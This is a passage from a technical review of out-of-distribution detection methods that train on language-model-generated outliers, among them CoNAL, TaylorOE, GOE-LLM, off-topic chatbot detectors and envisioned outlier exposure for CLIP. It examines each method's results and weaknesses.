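CoNAL is meant for classifiers that may decline to answer, so Xu and colleagues also report the area under the accuracy-coverage curve (AUAC). This is the classifier's accuracy when it answers only the inputs it is most confident about, averaged over all possible shares of inputs answered, with every answer on an outlier counted as an error. CoNAL's average AUAC was 92.3%, compared with 89.3% for ordinary training and 90.0% for the best earlier method by this measure.

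AUAC can be high even when detection is poor. On TACRED, AUAC was 91.1% while AUROC was at chance, which is possible only if outliers are rare in the test set. Their share is given as about 80% in an appendix to the paper, but this must be a mistake, because even a perfect detector would then reach an AUAC of only 52%.

### How often the names and examples are wrong

Xu and colleagues used a thesaurus to remove some of the names generated for the splits, then sorted the rest by hand for every split.

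| Dataset | New class | Known class | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-10 | 40.0% ("time") | 52.2% ("person") | 7.8% ("August 27") |
| AGNews | 81.7% ("food") | 3.3% ("technology") | 14.9% ("ology") |
| Emotion | 83.9% ("serenity") | 11.1% ("frustration") | 5.1% ("app") |
| TACRED | 73.6% | 12.1% | 14.3% |

More than half of the names for TREC-10 were false outliers, because its known classes are very broad. One of them, "entity", covers questions about any kind of object or event, so a name can be missing from the list of known classes and still belong to "entity". Filtering the names with a thesaurus doesn't help much, because a thesaurus lists synonyms, not members of a category. The filter removed about a fifth of the names for TREC-10 and Emotion, where the labels are common English words, and only 2% for AGNews and TACRED.

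The generated examples were less reliable than the names. Xu and colleagues labelled 100 generated texts by hand for each of the four AGNews splits. On average, 41% came from new classes and 50.5% from known ones, even though 82% of the names were new. If the same rates hold for the full set, about 50,000 of the 100,000 AGNews examples used to train a classifier were false outliers. GPT-J imitated the style of the stories in its prompt well, but its text often didn't match the label at the end. In the Business test, given the label "relationships", it produced an item about the swimmer Michael Phelps moving house while he finishes his Olympic career, which reads much like sports news.

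Asking for new class names still helped. Without those names, when GPT-J's prompt contained only examples of the known classes and an instruction to write a news headline, 26% of its texts belonged to new classes.

### Whether names or examples are the bottleneck

The oracle comparisons suggest that the quality of the examples limits CoNAL more than the choice of names does. Using the true class names raised the average AUROC by 1.2 points, and then replacing the generated texts with true outliers, under the same loss, raised it by another 7.4. The second gain was larger on every dataset, with gains of 1.2 and 6.3 points on TREC-10, 2.3 and 6.8 on AGNews, 0.8 and 4.6 on Emotion, and 0.3 and 11.9 on TACRED.

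The results suggest that the names were not the main problem. AGNews gained more from the true name than TREC-10 did, even though TREC-10 had by far the worst list. Replacing GPT-3 with GPT-J for naming lowered the average AUROC only from 79.4% to 78.7%, although GPT-J's lists were noisier and needed 100 runs instead of five. The audit of AGNews also shows directly that about half of the new names were lost when the model wrote the examples.

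The 1.2 points are hard to take at face value, though, because deleting the true name left similar names on the list. "Despair" and "disappointment" remained when "sadness" was the unseen emotion, and "technology" remained when Sci/Tech was unseen. GPT-J could therefore write examples of the unseen class without its exact name, so supplying that name made less difference than it would have if the list had missed the class. This also weakens Xu and colleagues' claim that the deletion makes their results an underestimate.

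A second problem is that the experiment measures the value of a name using a model whose examples often don't fit the name it was given. With a better model, the true name might help much more. The 7.4 points overstate what better writing could achieve, because the true outliers come from the same dataset as the test examples and share their sources, period and length. Even a flawless business story written from scratch wouldn't match the test examples so closely.

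Varying the size of the model that writes the examples tests more directly whether the examples limit performance, but the result is less clear. Xu and colleagues generated 100,000 examples with each of several models, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Larger models tended to do better, as expected if the examples were the limit. But every model's examples improved on ordinary training, and the smallest model, GPT-Neo, was competitive with GPT-2 Large, which is roughly five times its size. Xu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-Neo's larger training set. Size hardly mattered on the Emotion dataset, probably because a tweet can simply name the feeling. All these models are small by later standards, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model that reliably follows the label would help.

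With GPT-J, then, a developer with limited time should improve or check the examples before working on the list of names. This may not hold for models that write better examples. The choice of loss also limits performance. With true outliers, outlier exposure reached 96.7% and the contrastive loss only 88.0%, a gap of 8.7 points that neither names nor examples can explain.

### What false outliers do to the classifier

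Outlier exposure gave the best results with true outliers, but CoNAL doesn't use it. To help explain why, the next table shows the classifiers' accuracy, in percent, on inputs from known classes.

| Training | TREC-10 | AGNews | Emotion | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 96.6 | 96.1 | 97.7 | 95.0 |
| Outlier exposure, Wikipedia text | 96.6 | 96.1 | 97.6 | 94.8 |
| Outlier exposure, true outliers | 96.4 | 95.8 | 97.9 | 93.6 |
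| Outlier exposure, generated examples | 71.3 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
| CoNAL (contrastive loss, generated examples) | 96.4 | 96.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 |

On TREC-10, outlier exposure with generated examples lowered accuracy by 25 points. The loss caused no such drop with Wikipedia text or true outliers, nor did the generated examples with the contrastive loss, so the harm comes from combining the two. Detection also got worse, with AUROC falling from 76.6% to 74.2%.

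Generated text could differ from real outliers in other ways, so Xu and colleagues also built outlier sets for TREC-10 entirely from real questions, mixing questions from the unseen class with questions from the known classes. As the share of known-class questions rose, accuracy fell under outlier exposure but stayed stable under the contrastive loss. False outliers are therefore enough to lower accuracy under outlier exposure, even when none of the text is generated.

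Results on TREC-10 fell so much partly because the dataset is small, with about 2,800 training questions per split against 100,000 generated ones. When Xu and colleagues varied the number of generated examples, outlier exposure lowered both accuracy and AUROC on TREC-10 with more than 100 examples, and both dropped quickly once the generated set was larger than the training set. With the contrastive loss, detection kept improving as they added examples.

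They then cut AGNews down to see whether the same failure would occur on a larger dataset when training examples were scarce. With 30 real training examples, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by as much as 35 points compared with ordinary training, and with 300 it still lowered it by more than 25. The contrastive loss stayed within 10 points of ordinary training even for the smallest sets and matched it with 1,000 or more examples.

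With about 10,000 or more AGNews training examples, however, outlier exposure detected unseen topics better than the contrastive loss did, despite the false outliers. On the full dataset, its AUROC was 85.5%, compared with CoNAL's 82.6%, but its accuracy was half a point lower. It was also slightly ahead on TACRED, with 53.5% against 50.9%. A developer with a large training set might reasonably accept the lower accuracy. Outlier exposure on unchecked generated text is a bad idea when there are only a few hundred labelled examples, which is common in practice.

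### The same problem with images

*Taylor Outlier Exposure* (Fukuda and Aizawa, 2024) independently tested contaminated outlier sets, using photographs rather than generated examples. Half of the 50,000 CIFAR training images served as labelled data and the other half as false outliers, mixed in varying proportions with the cleaned set of 300,000 web images. The table gives the average AUROC over six outlier sets with CIFAR-100 as the known data. A classifier without outlier training reached 79.49% using the energy score.

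| Share of false outliers | Outlier exposure | WOODS | TaylorOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.96% | 89.84% | 91.60% |
| 50% | 85.00% | 89.98% | 91.18% |
| 90% | 74.62% | 85.99% | 88.00% |
| 95% | 71.90% | 83.48% | 84.57% |

On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure kept a little over half of its gain when half the set was contaminated, which is about the rate in the AGNews audit. At 90% contamination, it did worse than using no outliers. Contamination did much less harm on CIFAR-10, where outlier exposure kept about nine tenths of its gain at 50% and still slightly beat the untreated classifier at 95%. One likely reason is that CIFAR-10 had about 2,500 labelled images per class in this experiment, while CIFAR-100 had only about 250. This explanation would also fit the results on small text datasets.

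Fukuda and Aizawa attribute the harm to the shape of the loss. The uniform term has the strongest effect on inputs the classifier is most confident about, which are usually from known classes. False outliers therefore have a disproportionate influence on training.

Their remedy, TaylorOE, changes the logarithm in that term. For a probability $p$, the function $-\log p$ equals an infinite sum, and TaylorOE keeps only the first $t$ parts of it:

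$$-\log p = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^n}{n} \;\approx\; \sum_{n=1}^{t} \frac{(1-p)^n}{n}$$

(The paper prints $n!$ where the standard expansion has $n$.) The full sum grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, but the shortened one is bounded. With $t = 30$ it never exceeds 4.0, whereas $-\log 0.0001$ is 9.2. When the network assigns an image to one class with near certainty, the other classes have tiny probabilities, so the shortened loss is almost flat and barely changes the network. The contrastive loss has the same property. But TaylorOE still pushes less certain examples towards uniform predictions, and it did no worse on the clean set. However, the best $t$ depends on the contamination and the number of classes, and Fukuda and Aizawa had to tune it on validation data.

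*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) introduces WOODS, which trains a detector on a contaminated set without cleaning it first. WOODS was designed for the unlabelled inputs that a classifier collects in use, which are always a mixture of known and unseen classes. It trains the detector to reject as much of the mixture as possible while rejecting at most a small fixed share of the labelled known examples and keeping the classifier's error below a set limit. Known inputs in the mixture look like the labelled ones, so the detector can't reject many of them without also rejecting too many labelled examples. A developer could treat CoNAL's generated texts as such a mixture.

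The other option is to filter the set before training. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) gives every unlabelled input a score and keeps those above a threshold as candidate outliers. In two simulations with artificial data, 8.4% and 6.4% of the inputs it kept belonged to known classes. *Medix* (2025) also selects candidates first, then trains a detector to separate them from the labelled data. Filtering is probably harder for CoNAL because its prompts are designed to make the new examples resemble the known ones.

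### How many examples are needed, and at what price

CoNAL improved AUAC on all four datasets with 1,000 examples instead of 100,000, and on most of them with far fewer, although more examples generally gave better results. The naming step cost a few cents at the time. Writing the full set with GPT-J took several hours on one large graphics card, and training BERT took about half an hour, twice as long as ordinary training.

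Such a small set also takes little work to check by hand. Xu and colleagues labelled 400 examples for their audit. A developer could label 1,000 in the same way and delete the false outliers before training, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

Xu and colleagues checked whether GPT-J had memorised the test data by measuring what share of the short word sequences in its generated texts also occur in the test set. On AGNews, 4.1% of five-word sequences did, compared with 13.1% for real examples of the unseen class. On the other datasets, the share was also lower for generated texts than for real examples, so large-scale copying is unlikely.

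CoNAL also improved average AUAC for the base and large versions of two stronger classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, but the gains were clearer for the smaller versions. Replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-large, without any generated outliers, raised average AUAC by 2.8 points, nearly as much as the 3.0 points CoNAL added to BERT-base. A developer who can run a larger classifier can therefore get a similar improvement without the risk of false outliers.

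## Synthetic text outliers for toxicity, harm and reward models

GPT-J was the weak point of CoNAL, since about half of the news texts it generated belonged to known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Llama 3 70B, an open language model from Meta with more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-J. It also moves from news topics to toxicity detection, sentiment classification and tasks in language model development, such as training reward models.

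### From a prompt to a detector

Abbas and colleagues use Llama 3 70B to generate near outliers in one stage and far outliers in two stages. They filter the output and train a detector on it in one of two ways. They either add a binary layer to the classifier to label each input as known or an outlier, or train a model with an extra "none of these" class, whose softmax probability can serve as the outlier score.

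Suppose a toxicity classifier gives a maths problem logits of 1 for "toxic" and 4 for "not toxic". With only these two outputs, it gives "not toxic" a probability of 95%. If we add a third output for outliers and its logit is 6, that output gets 88% of the probability and "not toxic" falls to 12%.

Training with the extra class is more sensitive to false outliers than training with CoNAL's contrastive loss. If a generated text belongs to a known class and the model gives the outlier class a probability of 0.01, the slope of the loss with respect to the outlier logit is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. Training therefore pushes the text strongly out of its correct class, whereas the contrastive loss would barely push it. The method depends on clean generated text, so the wording of the prompts matters.

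### Far outliers and near outliers

The main toxicity tests use Civil Comments, a collection of readers' comments on news sites, as the known data. One outlier set is GSM8K, which contains school maths problems. On this pair, the energy score had an FPR95 of 96.36%, close to the 95% expected from a random score, compared with 0.00% for the detector trained on synthetic outliers.

The next table gives FPR95 for four other tests. BeaverTails is a collection of questions and answers sorted by kind of harm, and its two near-OOD sets are categories within it. The last column shows an oracle comparison, a detector trained on real outliers.

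| Known data | Outliers | Trained on synthetic outliers | Trained on real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | SST-2 (film reviews) | 10.16% | 0.055% |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen (statements about minority groups) | 12.66% | 4.79% |
| BeaverTails | First near-OOD set | 55.78% | 22.00% |
| BeaverTails | Second near-OOD set | 66.38% | 50.56% |

Maths problems are easy to separate from readers' comments because they differ in almost every way, including subject, vocabulary and layout. The detector needs to pick up only one of these differences. The generated problems don't have to be good, because even one with a wrong answer looks like a maths problem. Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026), in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, found that trained classifiers and simple statistics of a language model's internal signals both sort prompts into mathematics, code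 and ordinary language perfectly or almost perfectly. Trained classifiers did better only on harder tasks, such as telling Java from Python.

The energy score probably fails on such an easy task because the toxicity classifier learned only what separates abuse from ordinary comments. A problem about apples contains no abuse, so the classifier can label it "not toxic" with high confidence.

Near outliers share their style with the known data. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which tests whether a language model can stay within a permitted subject, also found near outliers much harder to detect than far ones for this reason. In BeaverTails, the known and unseen texts have the same format and often the same tone. An answer can also show more than one kind of harm, and no detector could cleanly classify such an answer as known or unseen.

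The oracle column, which shows results for a detector trained on real outliers, helps separate errors caused by the generated text from errors caused by the difficulty of the task. With film reviews, real outliers nearly eliminate the errors, so the 10.16% error with generated reviews comes from differences between them and the real ones. In the second BeaverTails test, a detector trained on real outliers still accepts half of them. Better generated examples could reduce the 66.38% error, but much of the difficulty lies in the categories themselves or in the classifier's ability to tell them apart. Better examples could help more in the first BeaverTails test, where real outliers would cut the error by 34 points.

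ToxiGen raises a different problem because its statements are also either toxic or harmless, so a toxicity classifier's two labels still apply to them. By the definitions used for images, this is closer to a change of style or source than to an unseen class. A moderation team would normally want the classifier to judge a statement about a minority group, not reject it as an outlier. A low FPR95 on this set shows that the detector can recognise where a text came from, which is useful only if the classifier's judgements on such texts are unreliable.

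### What the prompts reveal about the test

The prompts, which Abbas and colleagues print in full, name the subject of the test outliers:

- For GSM8K, they ask for maths problems, and they include the "####" mark that GSM8K puts before a final answer.
- For SST-2, they ask for film reviews.
- For ToxiGen, they name the minority groups that the dataset covers.
- For BeaverTails, they give the names of the dataset's harm categories.

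When the test set is GSM8K, the prompts ask for mathematics problems. They even specify a formatting detail, four hash signs in a row, that nobody would guess without having seen the dataset. If the test inputs contain the answers, a detector could reject most of them just by finding those signs.

Abbas and colleagues present the method as eliminating the dependence on external outlier data, and the detector does train without real outlier text. But whoever writes the prompts must know what the outliers will be about, and people usually lack outlier data because they don't know this. CoNAL used the true name of the unseen class only in an oracle comparison, and by that standard all the synthetic results in the table above are oracle comparisons too.

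The comparison with the energy score is therefore uneven. The energy score uses only a classifier trained on known data and has no information about mathematics. The 96.36-point gap between it and the synthetic detector combines the benefits of training on generated text and of knowing the test subject. To separate them, one could ask Llama for "texts that are not comments on news articles" and train on the output. One could also train the detector on generated maths problems and test it on film reviews. Results could drop considerably in both cases, given the earlier finding that an extra class works only when the training outliers resemble the test outliers.

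A fairer baseline would use the same information about the outliers' subject. For example, Llama could classify each test input as a maths problem or not, or a developer could write twenty maths problems by hand and train a detector on those. The comparison with real outliers doesn't have this flaw, because both detectors use information about the subject. In that comparison, the synthetic outliers do worse in all four tests, by 8 to 34 points of FPR95.

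In the near-OOD tests, Llama was given the names of the BeaverTails categories, but the detector using its synthetic outliers still missed more than half of the test outliers. This fits the CoNAL experiments, where true examples helped much more than the true name. A developer who knows the category in advance still needs examples that resemble the real ones.

Some developers do know what kinds of outliers to expect. The operator of a comment filter, for example, may know that users will paste in homework questions or film reviews, but have no collection of either. The method lets these developers quickly build a classifier for an expected kind of input. The results are evidence about detecting expected outliers, which is easier than preparing for classes nobody thought of.

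### Reward models and declining to answer

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use these scores to train the language model to answer better. A reward model trained on everyday conversation may give meaningless scores to answers about mathematics. Developers would then train the language model on those scores as if they were valid. An outlier detector could flag such answers so that developers can leave them out or have people score them. Abbas and colleagues also apply their detector to this setting.

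The experiments also test selective classification, in which the classifier declines to answer inputs that look like outliers. The benefit depends on how many outliers remain among the inputs it answers, which follows from FPR95 and the share of outliers. With 1,000 known inputs, 1,000 outliers and a threshold set to keep 95% of the known inputs, the classifier answers 950 known inputs, plus 10 outliers for each percentage point of FPR95.

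| Test | Known inputs answered | Outliers answered | Share of outliers among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, energy score | 950 | 964 | 50% |
| GSM8K, synthetic outliers | 950 | 0 | 0% |
| ToxiGen, synthetic outliers | 950 | 127 | 12% |
| BeaverTails, second near-OOD set, synthetic outliers | 950 | 664 | 41% |

These figures are calculated from the reported FPR95 values, assuming an even mixture of known inputs and outliers. On maths problems, declining to answer based on the energy score achieves nothing, because outliers still make up half of the inputs that are answered. On the harder BeaverTails set, the synthetic detector reduces that share from 50% to 41%, which would hardly justify rejecting fifty known inputs.

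When a language model is trained with a reward model, its answers change and may move towards texts that both the reward model and the detector misjudge. A fixed test set can't show this shift, so a developer would have to repeat the test on the new answers during training.

### Invented papers in a citation graph

*Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to text-attributed graphs. A typical example is a citation network, where each node is a paper with a title and abstract, and each link is a citation. The classifier uses both the text and the links to assign papers to known fields. The paper's system, GOE-LLM, gets outliers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, in two ways.

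The generator writes titles and abstracts for ten new papers in each unseen class, and these join the training set as outliers. Its prompt contains the true names of the unseen classes, so it has the same problem as the prompts for GSM8K. The identifier receives only the names of the known classes. It checks 200 unlabelled papers from the graph, and those it labels "none" because they fit no known field become the training outliers. The table gives AUROC on three citation networks and Wiki-CS, a graph of Wikipedia articles on computer science.

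| Graph | Best method without outliers | Generator | Identifier | Best with real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.1% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| Citeseer | 77.6% | 79.6% | 81.1% | 83.5% |
| Pubmed | 66.3% | 79.1% | 89.9% | 88.5% |
| Wiki-CS | 89.2% | 90.0% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

The identifier did better than the generator on every graph, even though it had no hint and made many mistakes. In a separate test with equal numbers of known and unseen papers, GPT-4o-mini was right about 72% of the time on Cora and 84% on Pubmed. The identifier has the advantage of selecting real papers, which often come from the unseen classes. This is possible only when the developer already has the unlabelled inputs, which is not the case when building a classifier for future papers.

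The gains are small except on Pubmed, which contains papers on diabetes. Two invented papers raised AUROC on Pubmed from 59.5% to 66.9%, ten raised it to 79.1% and twenty to 80.4%. These are averages of five runs, which varied considerably on this graph, with a standard deviation of about 7 points for the generator.

GOE-LLM also uses some real outliers, despite the claim that it needs none. Xu, Yao and colleagues choose the weight of the outlier term and decide when to stop training using a validation set with equal numbers of known papers and real outliers. On Pubmed, this set includes twenty labelled real outliers, twice as many outliers as the generator writes. The methods without outlier training use the same set to decide when to stop, so their comparison with GOE-LLM isn't badly skewed, but a developer without labelled outliers couldn't reproduce the procedure.

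A version of GOE-LLM with one extra class, using the identifier's papers, scored within about 1.3 points of AUROC of the ordinary version on three graphs, but 10 points lower on Wiki-CS. Xu, Yao and colleagues did not report results for an added binary layer because it performed too poorly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via LLM-Guided Outlier Generation for Text-attributed Graph* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to guide how outliers are generated for text-attributed graphs.

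### Off-topic questions to a chatbot

Single-purpose chatbots need similar detectors, since users also ask them about unrelated things. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) trained off-topic detectors on text generated by language models and warned that synthetic data may not fully represent real behaviour. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) test this in *Fence*, using real questions to a bank's cash-management chatbot.

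Their generator takes a definition of the chatbot's permitted topic and harmless questions from users, and writes off-topic questions. A second language model receives one real and one generated question, guesses which is which and explains its guess. A third step uses the explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt, and the cycle repeats until the changes stop helping. This is meant to remove signs that a question is synthetic, so the detector can't rely on them.

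Lakara and colleagues noticed a weakness in this design. All the real questions are harmless and all the generated ones are off-topic, so the second model can tell them apart by topic without judging how realistic they are. When the researchers let its prompt change too, the model drifted towards separating questions by topic, so they kept its prompt fixed.

They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small language model from Google, on 250 real and 250 generated questions. The test set had 154 permitted and 46 off-topic questions, all real and labelled by people. They report macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores. A class's F1 score combines the share of its questions that the detector finds with the share of questions it assigns to that class that belong there.

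| Detector | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma trained on questions from the full cycle | 0.66 | 76% |
| Gemma trained on questions from a single pass | 0.45 | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt | 0.45 | 72% |
| Gemma without this training | 0.44 | 77% |

A detector that called every question permitted would be right on 154 of 200, for an accuracy of 77% and a macro F1 of 0.44. Gemma without training got exactly the same scores, and the single pass did hardly better. The full cycle clearly helped, though 46 off-topic questions are a small sample and an F1 of 0.66 is modest. The full cycle's prompts start from the chatbot's purpose, and the test uses questions from actual users, so this result is probably a better guide to ordinary use than the perfect score on GSM8K.

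In *How DDAIR you?*, Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues (2026) study chatbots that sort requests into intents, such as "check balance" or "report lost card". They generate extra examples of known intents and compare each example's sentence vector with those of the other intents. If an example is closer to another intent than to its own, the language model rewrites it. The same check could catch some false outliers, but it would also remove genuine near outliers that resemble a known intent.

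Other methods avoid writing outlier text from scratch. In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) create some outliers by blending the vectors of known intents and take others from unrelated text. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) reuses known requests, so its training data contains no hint about the unseen ones. It trains a language model on a request with three candidate intents that include the right one, then on the same request with three wrong intents, for which the correct answer is "out of scope". The model learns to reject a list that doesn't fit, which is what it must do when a new kind of request arrives.

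Intent test sets can also make detectors look better than they are. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a toolkit for training text classifiers, sorts its test outliers into grades that range from unseen intents in the same domain to generated gibberish. It weights the grades equally, so a large share of the average score comes from inputs that should be very easy to reject.

A large language model can also do the detection itself. On CLINC150, a collection of requests with 150 known intents, *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) found that Claude caught 85.6% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 58.1% for a trained RoBERTa classifier, and that the two had similar accuracy on known requests. But GPT-5.2 did poorly at the bank, perhaps because a description of one broad topic sets less clear limits than a list of 150 named intents. Where a large model works well, the main reason to generate outliers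 and train a small detector is to save time and money on each request.

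## Envisioned outlier exposure: adding a language model's class names to CLIP

CoNAL's language models were better at naming new classes than at writing examples of them. With CLIP, a developer can add the names to the list of known classes without generating examples.

### Giving CLIP the right names

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) measured how much the correct names of outlier classes help CLIP detect outliers. They gave CLIP the names of both the known and the outlier classes, applied softmax across the combined list, and scored each image by the total probability of the known names. The table gives AUROC.

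| Known classes | Outliers | Names added | Known names only | With added names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | the ten CIFAR-10 classes | 69.49% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | the hundred CIFAR-100 classes | 89.17% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | "number" | 93.05% | 99.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | "number" | 96.90% | 99.95% |

The two values of 94.68% are the same result because both rows use the same 110 names. Swapping the roles of the two datasets turns every score $p$ into $1-p$ and leaves the AUROC unchanged. For comparison, the researchers sorted CIFAR images themselves and estimated a human AUROC of 96% on this pair.

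Fort and colleagues had in mind developers who know the outliers' names but have no images of them. For developers who don't know the names, the last column is an oracle comparison.

### Names taken from each test image

Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, objected that nobody has the true names of the unseen classes in practice. Their system, ZOC, gets candidate names from the test image. They trained a text generator on top of CLIP's image network, using COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. At test time the generator describes the image word by word, and ZOC keeps the few most probable words at each position, because the single best caption would contain too few different words. ZOC then adds these candidates to the names of the known classes and uses the candidates' total probability as the outlier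 score.

In one example, the known classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog, and the image shows a boat. The candidate words don't include "boat", but ZOC still rejects the image because other candidate words match it better than the known class names do.

This design can produce false outlier labels for known images, because a good caption for a known image describes the known class. ZOC merges identical words, so a second "dog" does no harm, but "puppy" would count as a candidate outlier label and take probability away from "dog". ZOC also has to run the generator on every image, and Cao and colleagues consider it ill-suited to large datasets.

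### One list for all images

Cao and colleagues' own method, envisioned outlier exposure (EOE), asks a language model for names once, before any test image arrives. The developer can compute CLIP's vectors for these names in advance. The main experiments use GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, and average the results of three lists. The developer picks one of three prompts:

- For far outliers, the prompt lists all the known classes. It asks the model to group them into broad categories by appearance, then to name classes that look like those categories but have no direct relation to them. For a list of 101 dishes, the answers include orchid, sunflower and neon graffiti.
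- For near outliers, the prompt takes one known class at a time and asks for things from other domains that look similar. For horse, the answers are zebra, giraffe and deer.
- For fine-grained outliers, the prompt asks for other members of the same category, such as bird species missing from the list. For a list of 50 dishes, the answers include durian, affogato and pizza.

The standard list has three names per known class for near outliers and 500 names in total for each of the other two tasks. EOE then deletes any name that exactly matches a known class name. If "horse" is a known class, for example, this removes "horse" but not "pony".

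The answers for horse don't fully follow the instruction, since a zebra is hardly from another domain. But zebra is one of the twenty classes that serve as outliers in the test, and pizza is an unseen class in the food test. CoNAL's experiments deleted generated names that matched unseen classes, whereas EOE deletes only the names of known classes. Cao and colleagues argue that a list can't be expected to contain the actual outliers and that EOE helps without them. They don't report a run with the matching names removed, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from correct guesses. Correct guesses could account for a fair amount of the gain in the bird test, where the model names 500 species and only 100 are unseen.

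### How a wrong name can help

Let $p_i(x)$ be the softmax probability of name $i$ over all $K$ known and $L$ generated names. The EOE score is

$$S_{\text{EOE}}(x) = \max_{i \le K} p_i(x) \;-\; \beta \max_{K < k \le K+L} p_k(x)$$

with $\beta = 0.25$ in the main results. An image scores high if it matches a known name well and matches no generated name well.

For the ten everyday classes, GPT-3.5 generated the name "submarine". In the tests, images of steam locomotives matched this name better than any other on the combined list, so EOE classified them as outliers even though "locomotive" was not on the list.

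Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a locomotive a probability of 0.30 for "garbage truck", 0.25 for the other nine known classes together and 0.45 for "submarine". Without "submarine" on the list, the photograph's score is its top probability, 0.30/0.55 = 0.545. With "submarine", the score is 0.30 − 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1875. A photograph of a garbage truck might get 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, which gives a score of 0.842 without "submarine" and 0.7875 with it. Adding "submarine" therefore doubles the gap between the two scores, from about 0.30 to 0.60. For this to work, "submarine" only has to match the locomotive better than it matches the garbage truck.

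In practice the effect is smaller. The published formula has no softmax temperature, which amounts to a temperature of 1 on raw cosine similarities, as in most of the MCM experiments. CLIP's similarities differ so little that each of 40 names then gets a probability close to 1/40. Under these conditions the score is approximately

$$S_{\text{EOE}} \approx \frac{1}{K+L}\Big[(1-\beta) + s_{\text{known}} - \beta\, s_{\text{gen}} - (1-\beta)\,\bar{s}\Big]$$

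where $s_{\text{known}}$ and $s_{\text{gen}}$ are the image's best similarities to a known and a generated name, and $\bar{s}$ is its average similarity to all names. Say the locomotive has similarities of 0.24 to "garbage truck" and 0.26 to "submarine", while the garbage truck has 0.30 and 0.20. Every other similarity is 0.18. The expression in brackets differs by 0.06 between the two images without the penalty and by 0.075 with it, so the penalty widens the gap by a quarter.

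Generated names therefore affect the score through both the softmax and the penalty. Cao and colleagues measured the two effects by varying $\beta$. On ImageNet-1K, MCM has an FPR95 of 42.77%. Adding 500 names with $\beta = 0$, so that they only enter the softmax, lowers it to 37.54%. Setting $\beta$ to 0.25 adds the penalty and lowers it to 30.09%.

A larger penalty can make detection much worse. In the near tests, with three names per known class, $\beta = 1$ raised the average FPR95 to 31.30%, compared with 11.20% for MCM. A photograph of a horse also matches "zebra" fairly well, so a heavy penalty rejects too many known images. Cao and colleagues recommend values between 0.25 and 0.5, based on tests with the same outlier sets as the main results. A developer without outliers couldn't repeat those tests.

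### Errors from the names and errors from CLIP

Cao and colleagues also ran CLIP with the true outlier names. This oracle comparison helps show whether the remaining errors come from bad names or from CLIP failing to use good ones. The table gives FPR95.

| Test | MCM | EOE | True names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, average of two tests | 11.20% | 9.07% | 0.20% |
| Fine-grained, average of four tests | 68.72% | 60.52% | 40.01% |
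| – birds | 83.58% | 74.74% | 61.23% |
| – cars | 83.99% | 76.83% | 58.31% |
| – food | 43.38% | 37.95% | 11.34% |
| – cats and dogs | 63.92% | 52.55% | 29.17% |
| ImageNet-1K against places | 44.71% | 30.16% | 13.24% |
| ImageNet-1K against textures | 57.85% | 57.53% | 24.29% |

In the near tests, almost all of EOE's remaining errors come from the generated names, because CLIP makes hardly any with the true names. EOE closed only about a fifth of the gap between MCM and CLIP with the true names. The names also cause many of the errors on food, where the true dish names would lower FPR95 by another 27 points. On birds, CLIP accepts 61% of images of unseen species as known even when it has all their names. The true names would still improve on EOE by 13.5 points, but the larger problem is that CLIP can't reliably match many of these species to their names.

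However, an earlier method, CLIPN, reached 53.33% on cars, which is better than CLIP with the true names, so those names don't set a strict limit on performance. CLIPN trains an extra text network on a large dataset so that CLIP can also represent the absence of a class. Its fine-grained average of 56.05% was better than EOE's, although EOE did better in the near tests and was about level on ImageNet-1K. Some of the errors in the last column must therefore come from CLIP's text network or from the score, and further training can remove them.

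The fine-grained gain of 3.59 points that Cao and colleagues report is over MaxLogit, which uses the highest similarity to a known class name without softmax and averages 64.11%. One passage of the paper describes it as the gain over MCM, but that gain is 8.20 points.

The smaller figure is more useful because MCM's softmax worsens results in fine-grained tests, so any method that weakens its effect will look good beside MCM. Adding names probably does this whether or not they are good guesses. When all the names are birds, the average similarity $\bar{s}$ mostly measures how much the image looks like a bird, and names of other things dilute this. When Cao and colleagues ran the bird test with the far prompt, which asks for things that are not birds, the FPR95 was 77.84%, better than MCM's but slightly worse than MaxLogit's 76.89%. With the proper prompt, EOE was only 2 points better than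 MaxLogit on birds and almost 5 points worse on cars.

The same caution applies to far outliers when the known classes are bird species. EOE lowered FPR95 from MCM's 7.10% to 0.12%, but MaxLogit reached 0.19% without any generated names.

### What GPT-3.5 proposed for ImageNet-1K

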